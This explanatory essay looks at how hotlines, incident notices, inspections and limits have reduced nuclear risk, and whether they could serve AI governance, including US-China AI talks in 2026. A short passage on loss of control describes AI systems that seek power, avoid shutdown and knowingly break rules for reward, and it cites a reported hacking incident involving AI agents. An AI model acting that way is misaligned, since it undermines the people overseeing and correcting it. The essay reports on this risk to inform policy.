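# Hotlines, inspections and limits: how states have reduced catastrophic technological risk, and whether the same measures could work for AI

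## What hotlines, inspections and limits are meant to do

A catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology will do harm from which a country, or all of humanity, might not recover. For example, radar operators might mistake a meteor for an incoming missile, and their government might launch its own nuclear weapons before anyone found the mistake. A small group might breed a dangerous pathogen and release it. The people running an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on its own might lose control of it and be unable to regain it.

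Governments have rarely given up dangerous technologies altogether. More often, rivals have kept them and agreed on smaller measures, such as a direct line between two leaders, a warning before a missile test, a visit by foreign inspectors or a ceiling on the number of weapons. Much of the experience with these measures comes from nuclear weapons, and people who worry about AI have looked to it for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this and collects the usual objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies develop much of it, and it is hard to detect. Whether the lessons apply to AI depends partly on what each measure does.

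### Arms control without disarmament

These bargains are usually called arms control. The most widely accepted definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to restrain its "scope and violence if it occurs", or to cut the political and economic costs of preparing for it (quoted in Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*).

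That definition specifies goals but doesn't mention weapons, so a telephone line between two capitals qualifies if its purpose is to prevent an accidental war, even though neither side gives up any missiles. Vaynman's list ranges from limits on the number, type and location of weapons to measures against accidental war and surprise attack.

Other writers defined arms control differently. *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post by the analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, collects definitions from 1960 and 1961. Robert Bowie's covered agreements to regulate some aspect of the parties' military capability, so it might not include a hotline. Under Donald Brennan's definition, any measure should remove more danger than it introduces.

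Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that first appeared in 1960, argued that the superpowers had reason to cooperate over the forces they pointed at each other. A gain for one need not be a loss for the other, because both could lose. Both wanted to avoid a war that began in false alarm or panic, and both might save money by forgoing weapons that cancelled each other out. They could cooperate without trust, and Schelling suspected that open distrust might even help, since pretending to trust each other made it harder to think clearly about the shared interest. Cooperation did not have to mean fewer weapons either. The right answer in a given case might be more arms, fewer, different ones, or an added arrangement covering the existing ones.

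### What goes wrong, and which measure answers it

Jervis pointed out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, it needs a theory of what causes war. The same is true of measures to prevent other catastrophes. Hotlines, inspections and limits address different causes, and a measure aimed at the wrong cause does little good.

The first danger is that a government mistakes an accident or a routine signal for the start of an attack. Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that an accident alone does not start a war, because war takes a decision. Haste turns an accident into that decision. If whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, a government with an ambiguous radar picture fears to wait, because it could lose the missiles it would need to retaliate. It also knows that its rival is under the same pressure, and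 that the rival knows this too. Each therefore has a reason to fire before the other fires out of fear. Without the advantage of going first, both could wait for better evidence.

A hotline is a direct communication link that governments keep ready for a crisis, when a message can help even if only minutes remain. A notification is a message that one state has agreed to send another about a specified event, such as a missile launch or an accident. Schelling described what a government might want to tell the other side after an accident: that it happened, that the government knows it was an accident, and that the other side should wait until the situation is clearer before acting. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both superpowers feared that events could escalate out of control in this way. Diplomats class many such arrangements as confidence-building measures, which make rivals' conduct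 easier to interpret without limiting what they may possess. These measures do not protect against a government that has already decided to attack.

Fear of secret cheating is a different problem, and better communication may not solve it. Suppose two states would both be safer and richer if each built fewer missiles. Vaynman explains that either can gain an edge by building in secret, and that a state that shows restraint while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if it had kept arming. So an honest government may refuse a good agreement, or abandon one that nobody has broken. A promise over the telephone does little to reassure it, because a cheating government would make the same promise.

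Inspections address that fear. Outsiders visit a site, or stay there, and check it against a rule or the owner's own statement of what it holds. With more intrusive checks, inspectors are more likely to discover a violation and to discover it sooner. That may deter cheating, and if it does not, the other side has time to respond. The drawback is that inspectors may see things unrelated to the agreement. In 1988 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness they demanded of the Soviet Union against its effect on American security.

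Limits set how much of something a party may have, make or do, and a ban sets that amount at zero. They are meant to reduce the danger of having too many weapons, which remains even when rivals are honest and understand each other perfectly. More weapons can mean more chances for an accident, and a war fought with ten thousand warheads destroys more than one fought with a hundred.

But Schelling stressed that having fewer weapons is not always safer. If a country's force is small enough for an enemy to destroy in one surprise attack, its leaders must fire at the first alarm or risk losing the means to fire. He gave the example of bombers that an air force keeps permanently in flight. They may well have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but they survive a surprise attack, so their government can wait before responding, and its enemy, knowing this, can be calmer too. A limit that grounded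 them might therefore reduce accidents but make an accidental war more likely. Cheating also brings a bigger advantage when forces are small, since a hundred hidden missiles matter far more against a rival with none than against one with ten thousand, so deeper cuts depend more on inspection.

An older objection to these measures is that wars come from aggressive states, not from misunderstanding. Jervis took it seriously. Threats and insecurity may have brought on the war of 1914, but British conciliation helped bring on the war of 1939, and a hotline to Berlin would not have changed that. He replied that an aggressive state can still stumble into a war it does not want. This seems right, but it means only that the measures can lower the part of the risk that comes from error, suspicion and excess. They would largely fail to stop a determined aggressor.

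### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. Engineers set up a network of simple calculating units, joined by connections of varying strength, and feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the network makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the strength of the connections so that the network does better. The model learns its skills this way, without anyone writing them out by hand. This first stage takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check.

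Training produces the model weights, which are numbers that give the strengths of the connections. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a developer that publishes them cannot take them back.

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to a blog summary of the same report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Eight billion people doing one sum a second would need about 400 million years to do that many. The work runs on AI accelerators, specialised chips that do many operations at once, and the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Developers house them in data centres, large buildings with the power and cooling the chips need.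 More compute generally makes a model more capable, but Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains had come increasingly from the refining stage and from letting models work longer on each question.

AI capability has no obvious unit, which makes it hard to inspect or limit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Chips and data centres come closest to being countable, which is why so many proposals start with them.

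### Three ways AI could lead to catastrophe

Misuse means using an AI system to do deliberate harm. Developers worry most openly about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A hotline between governments does not address this danger, because it comes from a third party who has signed no agreement. Limits on which models developers may build or release, and to whom, might address it.

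Loss of human control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The argument for taking this seriously starts from how systems are trained. Rewards shape what a system does, but developers remain largely ignorant of why it does it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. For most of these goals, more power and resources would help, and being shut down would usually be a hindrance. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet pose such a risk. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see newer evidence as a sign that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. That evidence includes reports on a hacking incident that investigators in August traced through the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. They do not think catastrophe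 is inevitable, and how likely such systems are to take power from people remains in dispute.

The remaining danger is that AI could set off a war between states, and Schelling's logic applies to it almost unchanged. Rendall and colleagues argue that automated forces would leave leaders less time to decide, that rivals could easily disagree about who is stronger, and that a state might attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive lead. They also give reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss AI far beyond human ability as science fiction, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so attacking the other's data centres would be a desperate step. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rivals tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. This would help each judge whether the other was close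 to something dangerous, and could help prepare for later inspections.

Loss of control fits the older scheme less well, because the danger does not come from an enemy's decision. But a government whose AI system had broken into another country's networks would badly want to quickly convince that country that it had not ordered an attack.

### Capping a risk and delaying it

A small yearly risk becomes a large one over enough years. If the chance of catastrophe in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The yearly figures below are illustrations, not estimates of any real risk.

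| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% |

A measure that halves the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total risk over fifty years from 39.5% (1 − 0.99^50) to 22.2% (1 − 0.995^50). This saves a great many lives in expectation, but it only doubles the time taken to reach the same total risk, so a century at 0.5% is about as dangerous as fifty years at 1%.

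Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. The formula supports this only if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every year, the total risk stays below 10% however many years pass. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly risk keeps falling, which no formula can determine.

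Capping a risk means holding p at or below some level for as long as the rule lasts, while delaying a risk means postponing the date when people start to run it. Suppose a new technology would bring a risk of 1% a year, and governments hold it back for ten years. The total risk over the next fifty years falls from 39.5% to 33.1%, because people run the risk for only forty of them. But the total over the first fifty years with the technology is still 39.5%, because delay alone doesn't change the yearly risk. If researchers and governments use those ten years to halve the yearly risk, the total over the next fifty years drops to 18.2%.

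With AI, a limit is easy to confuse with a delay, because capping compute does not cap risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a low, fixed cap on compute. Such a cap slows progress, so it is a form of delay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft agreement that would close this gap by restricting research as well as chips, to delay the creation of AI far more capable than people.

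Finke also warns that companies which expect a limit to lapse on a known date could spend the interval preparing for a burst of development the day after. He proposes tying any loosening to progress in research on making AI safe and in society's ability to absorb the shocks. None of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed includes such a test for when its purpose has been met. Since nobody yet knows what the test for AI should be, he would impose the limit for five years and have a new organisation propose a test in that time. It would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the test, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse.

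## Hotlines between leaders in a crisis

A direct line requires less of rivals than almost any other measure, and either government can leave it unused. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union failed for years to agree on one. They changed course because their messages took hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to a teletype

In October 1962, American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, then bargained with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, largely by letter. An official message typically took about six hours to deliver. When Khrushchev sent a long letter offering a settlement, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it, and a second letter with tougher terms arrived before the Americans had answered the first. Soviet diplomats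 in Washington sent their telegrams home through a commercial company, and could only hope that its messenger would take them to the office without delay. At one point Khrushchev replied over Radio Moscow because it was quicker.

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's team had two contradictory letters from Moscow and based its decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted. Because messages were slow, each leader was responding for hours at a time to a position the other might already have dropped, while their forces were close enough to start fighting. The slow messages did not cause the crisis, however, and the two leaders settled it without a hotline.

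Schelling and Jess Gorkin, who edited the American magazine *Parade*, had proposed a direct line in 1958, but negotiations stalled until after the crisis. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed their first bilateral arms control agreement, which established the line. The line opened on 30 August.

The Moscow-Washington hotline was a teletype, a machine that prints text sent over a wire, not the red telephone shown in films. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that its planners rejected the telephone because a leader might lose their temper or phrase something badly, or an interpreter might make a mistake. Writing would give both sides time to think. Leaders wrote in their own language, and translators worked at the receiving end. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio link through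 Tangier served as a backup in case the cable was cut, as happened once when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it.

The two countries have modernised the line three times. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite links, which came into use in 1978, and signed a separate agreement on nuclear accidents. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which were working by 1986 and later replaced the teletype. In 2007 they built a computer network for email, which has operated since 1 January 2008.

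### What a hotline is supposed to do

The politicians who had lived through October 1962 mainly wanted a way to manage the next crisis. Strategists saw two further uses for a hotline, and Miller traces both to Schelling. If war broke out, a hotline might help to keep it limited, because two sides can respect a limit, such as sparing each other's cities, only if both know what it is. It might also help to end the war by letting the two sides negotiate a ceasefire. Neither use has been tested in a nuclear war.

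The case for a hotline in a crisis rests on five premises:

1. The danger comes from one side misreading the other.
2. A fast message can correct the misreading.
3. The other side answers.
4. It believes what it reads.
5. The link still works when leaders need it.

A hotline does little good in a crisis where one of these premises is false. There is still a case for having one, since a single success could justify keeping it through decades of disuse. Real crises show which premises are weakest.

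### Misreadings, and how far speed corrects them

The Six-Day War of June 1967 is the only crisis for which scholars have ready access to the hotline messages. Israel was fighting Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The United States backed Israel and the Soviet Union backed the Arab states, and both superpowers feared that the war would draw them into fighting each other. In six days they exchanged twenty messages, nearly all between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin.

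On 8 June the line worked as its designers had hoped. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and Johnson wrote to Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin first learned of the attack from this exchange. According to Simon and Simon, the Soviet leaders passed the information on to Egypt and told Johnson they had. Without the message, a Soviet or Egyptian officer might have taken those aircraft for the start of an American intervention.

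The main danger that week, though, was a conflict of interests rather than misreading, and better information would not have removed it. The Soviet Union had set off the crisis on 12 May by giving Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops near Syria. For the next three weeks, as war came closer, neither superpower used the hotline. On 10 June, Kosygin understood that Israel was still advancing into Syria after accepting a ceasefire. He warned Johnson that the superpowers were heading for a clash and a "grave catastrophe", and threatened Soviet action, including military action, if Israel did not stop.

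The exchange was fast. Moscow sent the threat at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, it reached Johnson at 9:05, and his reply went out at 9:39, according to records listed in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat in his messages and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, but he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights.

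Miller thinks the hotline intensified the crisis at a critical moment, but Desmond Ball, an Australian expert on nuclear command systems, thought the same exchange may have prevented a confrontation. Kosygin could have sent the threat through an ambassador, so the hotline added only speed, both to the threat and to the reply that calmed the situation.

American leaders have also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The hotline's creators did not intend it for such messages, but they are not always harmful. A clear threat can stop a rival from taking a step that it did not know would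 provoke a response.

Fast communication can also lead leaders to decide before information from slower channels arrives. On 10 June the Soviet leadership told a KGB officer, Boris Sedov, to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would respond if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, it was too late for the answer to matter. If the morning's messages had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have decided whether to intervene before hearing it. A hotline also doesn't ensure that governments send messages quickly. On 6 June the Soviet leadership took about ten hours to send a message after deciding what to say, and the message only repeated a position on which diplomats at the United Nations had already reached deadlock.

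Leaders cannot use a hotline to correct a misreading that nobody has noticed. In November 1983 some Soviet officials apparently feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated the release of nuclear weapons, was cover for a real attack. Neither side is known to have used the hotline during the exercise. American leaders seem to have learned of the alarm only afterwards, so they had no reason to send a message. A government that expects a surprise attack is also unlikely to ask its enemy whether one is coming.

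An accident is a much better case for a hotline, because whoever caused it knows there is something to explain. On 28 December 1984 a Soviet missile went astray and crashed in Finland. There is only thin evidence, which seems to go back to a British tabloid, that Moscow used the hotline to tell Washington the launch was a mistake. If it did, this was a model use of the line.

### When nobody answers

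The United States and China agreed on a hotline in the late 1990s. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained the crew. American officials tried repeatedly to reach Chinese leaders and got no response. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had drifted across the United States, China's military refused to take a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, records that researchers thought the military refused because the two sides' militaries saw the threat differently.

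A government may leave a hotline call unanswered on purpose. If it objects to foreign spy planes near its coast, it may not want to make those flights safer by promising to answer after a collision. It may also be refusing contact as a public protest, which answering would undermine. Neither incident came close to nuclear war, so they are weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders would answer if one seemed imminent. But they suggest that calls on a line set up for smaller accidents could go unanswered, which matters for the channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026.

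States do not always use their hotlines in a crisis. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile that landed in Pakistan, which reportedly prepared to strike back. The two countries had a hotline for such an emergency, but India reportedly did not use it. Pakistan held its fire even though India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how much a hotline's usefulness depends on what the two sides want. A line connects the officers who direct the two countries' military operations. By India's account, its officer tried to explain the first Indian strikes to the Pakistani side soon after they took place on 7 May, and got a curt refusal. By 10 May both governments were ready to stop, and when the Pakistani officer called that day over the same line, the two agreed to stop firing at five that afternoon. This is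 a rare example of a hotline helping to end a fight between nuclear powers, but how much it helped is unclear, because American officials were also pressing both governments. President Donald Trump took credit for the ceasefire, and India denied that anyone had mediated.

### Why a leader would believe the message

A false reassurance is easy to send, so a reassuring message carries more weight when the recipient can check it. On 6 June 1967 Johnson complained to Kosygin about Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the Six-Day War, and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Simon and Simon recount that Moscow then asked its own ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting. The ships reported that none had, and the Soviet press stopped making the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, and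 American diplomats kept working to rebut a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

On 10 June it was the Soviets who checked an American claim. Johnson had passed on word that Israel was ceasing its attacks in Syria, and Kosygin replied that Soviet information did not support this. Johnson was relying on Israel's promises, which he could not guarantee. He must have seemed either badly informed or dishonest to Moscow.

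Simon and Simon also suspect that the first hotline message of the war, on 5 June, was partly a diversion to buy time for the Arab armies. The message called for peace in vague terms and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had inspected the hotline equipment before the war and remarked that it might soon be needed. These details are consistent with a message drafted in advance, but they don't show that it was meant to deceive, because a slow committee that wanted peace could have written the same text.

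Simon and Simon take a more hopeful view in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, arguing that using the line itself builds trust. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, objected in its review of hotlines that Simon and Simon offer little evidence for the underlying theory and seem to have picked crises that ended in cooperation. If so, the trust might have come from whatever made the two sides cooperate.

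### Mobile phones, and what would survive a nuclear strike

In 1963 a direct line was valuable because nothing else was as fast. Today leaders and their staff can reach each other by mobile phone, and in 2018 Trump gave the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct number to use if either had a problem. In peacetime, such calls do much of what a hotline does. The official line still has modest advantages, since its messages may be easier to authenticate and using it signals that the matter is serious.

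A dedicated line would be far more useful in a war, when ordinary networks may fail, but there is good reason to doubt that it would keep working. In 1983 a group of Harvard scholars warned that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Ball concluded in 1991 that it could not keep the two capitals connected throughout a nuclear war. Its terminals are in or near Washington and Moscow, which are obvious targets, and it depends on satellites that an enemy could attack. Ball found it ironic that the line would probably fail before most of the deaths occurred. The present computer network is newer than that assessment and its technical details are secret, so the line may be sturdier now. But according to a 2020 workshop report quoted by Miller, parts of the wider systems for commanding nuclear forces would probably fail under real stress.

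### How much hotlines reduce the risk

Founders Pledge sorted the 1967 messages by content and classed 85.7% as crisis management, 4.8% as threats and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. Those percentages correspond to 18, 1 and 2 items out of 21, one more than the usual count of messages. They don't measure the messages' effects, and one threat of war may matter more than 18 attempts at crisis management. They also cover only one crisis, whereas Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War. Governments may have kept other episodes secret, including the worst or the best ones.

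Researchers can't observe how the 1967 crisis would have gone without the hotline, so they have asked experts to estimate the value of hotlines. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people in one or more incidents before 2045, and how that forecast would change if a secure crisis network connected the leaders of all the nuclear states by 1 January 2030. Ninety-six of the experts and 37 of the superforecasters estimated the network's effect.

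| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Relative cut in that chance from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Range of the middle half of answers on the cut | 10% to 51% | 5% to 29% |
| Chance that states set up the network by 2033 | 15% | 10% |

A 5% risk spread evenly over about twenty years is roughly 0.25% a year. The study also looked at how often related events have happened. It found no known accidental or inadvertent nuclear detonation, but at least 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 2000s. Some lists of close calls have one every two or three years, while the strictest, which counts only cases where leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons, has one every 24 years. Estimates of how dangerous the past was, and of how much a better hotline would have helped, therefore depend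 heavily on judgement.

The 25% and 15% are therefore judgements rather than measured effects. They also apply to a hypothetical network that is better than today's hotlines, because it withstands damage to other infrastructure and every nuclear state actively takes part. Such a network would already have solved two of the hardest problems, that states may not answer and that the lines may not survive an attack. Even so, 11% of the experts expected no effect, and sceptics among the participants pointed out that states might ignore the network or use it to spread false information. Nobody in either group expected it to raise the risk. Very few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so the survey provides little evidence of how Chinese or Russian officials see such lines.

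A controlled wargame could come closer to measuring whether hotlines reduce escalation. Researchers would put many teams through the same imaginary crisis, give a random half of them a hotline, and compare how often each half escalated. Founders Pledge proposed this in 2022 and estimated that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. It knew of no such game then, and none has come to light since. The nearest studies tested other factors. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used a nuclear crisis game with 580 players to study the effect of cyber threats. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports randomised crisis games from 2023 that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. Both show that researchers could run a similar experiment on hotlines, although players may be calmer or more reckless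 than leaders in a real crisis.

### The insurance argument

Defenders of hotlines concede most of this. Miller accepts that leaders can ignore a hotline or use it to threaten or lie to each other, but still calls it an insurance policy worth having. Ball describes the costs of an improved hotline as "virtually insignificant" compared with its possible value in a nuclear war.

Founders Pledge made a rough calculation of that value. It assumed that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, that one war in five escalates from limited to all-out, and that a limited war would kill a million people and an all-out one a billion. If a hotline able to survive the first strikes prevented one in every thousand of those escalations, the share of wars that become all-out would fall from 20% to 19.98%. The expected saving would be 0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million, or about 2,000 lives a year.

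The weak point of this estimate is the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is a guess. If a surviving line made escalation more likely by the same amount, the same calculation would give 2,000 extra deaths a year. Founders Pledge admits that it does not know for certain whether such a line would make escalation more or less likely. Leaders might be more reluctant to escalate if they feared losing contact, and a dependable line would remove that fear.

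Hotlines probably help on balance. Without one, a government at war can still threaten its enemy by moving its forces or firing another missile, but it will struggle to show that it wants to stop, because almost anything it does with weapons will look like another attack. For rivals that already have hotlines, this argument favours making the existing links more robust over adding new ones, though a hotline doesn't help if the other side refuses to answer.

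## Notices of dangerous incidents, from missile launches to AI

A leader may decide not to use a hotline, but a notification leaves much less to decide. The two governments agree beforehand which events require a message, who sends it to whom, what it must contain and how soon it must arrive. When such an event happens, an officer fills in a form. Nobody has to consider whether a call would look weak, and the receiving officer has nothing to negotiate.

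Routine notices also make unannounced events stand out, such as a missile launch by a country that has announced every test for years. This only works for events that the other side can see for itself, which matters a good deal for AI.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement on 30 September 1971. Each government must tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each government must report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. Each must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory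 in the direction of the other. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

Most of these triggers call for judgement. A government that sees an odd radar track has to decide whether the track could lead to war, and it may not want to tell a rival that its own warning system is malfunctioning. The launch clause is different, because whether a missile flies towards the other country is a matter of fact. But the clause left out many launches, including Soviet tests fired across Siberia at the range on the Kamchatka peninsula, because those missiles never left Soviet territory.

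The danger at sea came from how crews behaved. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other at close range throughout the 1960s, and some captains deliberately risked collisions. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low near the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 therefore consists mostly of rules for crews. They must signal their manoeuvres, and they may not simulate attacks on the other navy's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. The agreement requires advance notice only of planned actions on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead. After an incident the navies exchange information through their attachés, and officers from both sides meet once a year to review complaints.

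The figures usually quoted for the agreement's effect are more than a hundred serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty potentially dangerous ones in 1982–83, though the two counts may not use the same definition. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, described incidents as "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, and the end of the Vietnam War may also have reduced incidents. But relations soured again after 1979, by which time the Soviet navy was larger and sailed further from home, and incidents did not return to their earlier level. That is fairly good evidence that the rules helped, though nobody can say how much of the fall they explain.

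The rules did little where the two governments disagreed about the law. On 12 February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the Soviet Union did not accept that the American ships had a right to sail through its territorial waters.

The notices had no office of their own until April 1988, when Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow. The two governments had agreed to set them up the previous September. Staff are on duty around the clock and exchange written messages in agreed formats over a dedicated link, while the hotline remains for emergencies. Some early supporters of the idea had hoped for a crisis centre where American and Soviet officers would work side by side. The centres instead mainly relay messages, which makes them easier to keep open because they can do this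 even when the governments disagree.

The launch-notification agreement of 31 May 1988 gave the centres regular work. It covers every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, whatever its direction. The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. This arrangement requires less judgement than the others because the launch is planned, the government owns the missile, and the other side's satellites will detect the launch whether or not a notice has arrived. Even when Russia suspended its part in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, it said it would go on sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

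A government can receive a notice in time and still fail to pass it to the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks before launching a research rocket on 25 January 1995. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides then activated the case from which a president can authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket came down in the Arctic, as planned.

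### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The United States and China have no such launch agreement. China gave Washington some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, though it was not obliged to. The two governments have taken three years to agree that they should be able to warn each other about AI incidents.

Talks between the United States and China on AI began at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. President Joe Biden promised to convene experts on AI risk, and both he and President Xi Jinping spoke of avoiding misunderstandings. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, saw this as an opening for an agreement like the one from 1971. The experts met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. The two sides had come with different aims, and China used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its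 AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, which relays Chinese state radio.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence about "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Beijing group Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing it, in its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks may have done so, but the sentence committed neither side to much, because it doesn't define human control or give either government a way to check what the other has automated. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

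President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and China's leader agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months. Citing the South China Morning Post, 최 reports in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* that disagreements over scope and timing delayed the talks, and that officials eventually made the first session part of trade negotiations.

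At that session, in New York on 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms that China's commerce ministry counts it as the first AI dialogue and as part of the trade talks. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

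Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit, and the White House published the result late on 25 September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese foreign ministry's version includes the same two commitments but still uses the term AI. The difference is probably only branding, but it is awkward because the two governments will soon have to agree on definitions.

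Progress after that was slow, at least in public. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A week later the South China Morning Post's sources described a two-stage plan in which technical teams would settle a basic framework for incidents before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, and work out the procedures afterwards. The teams were also considering a standing body that would include research institutes and companies.

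Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports these remarks alongside Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

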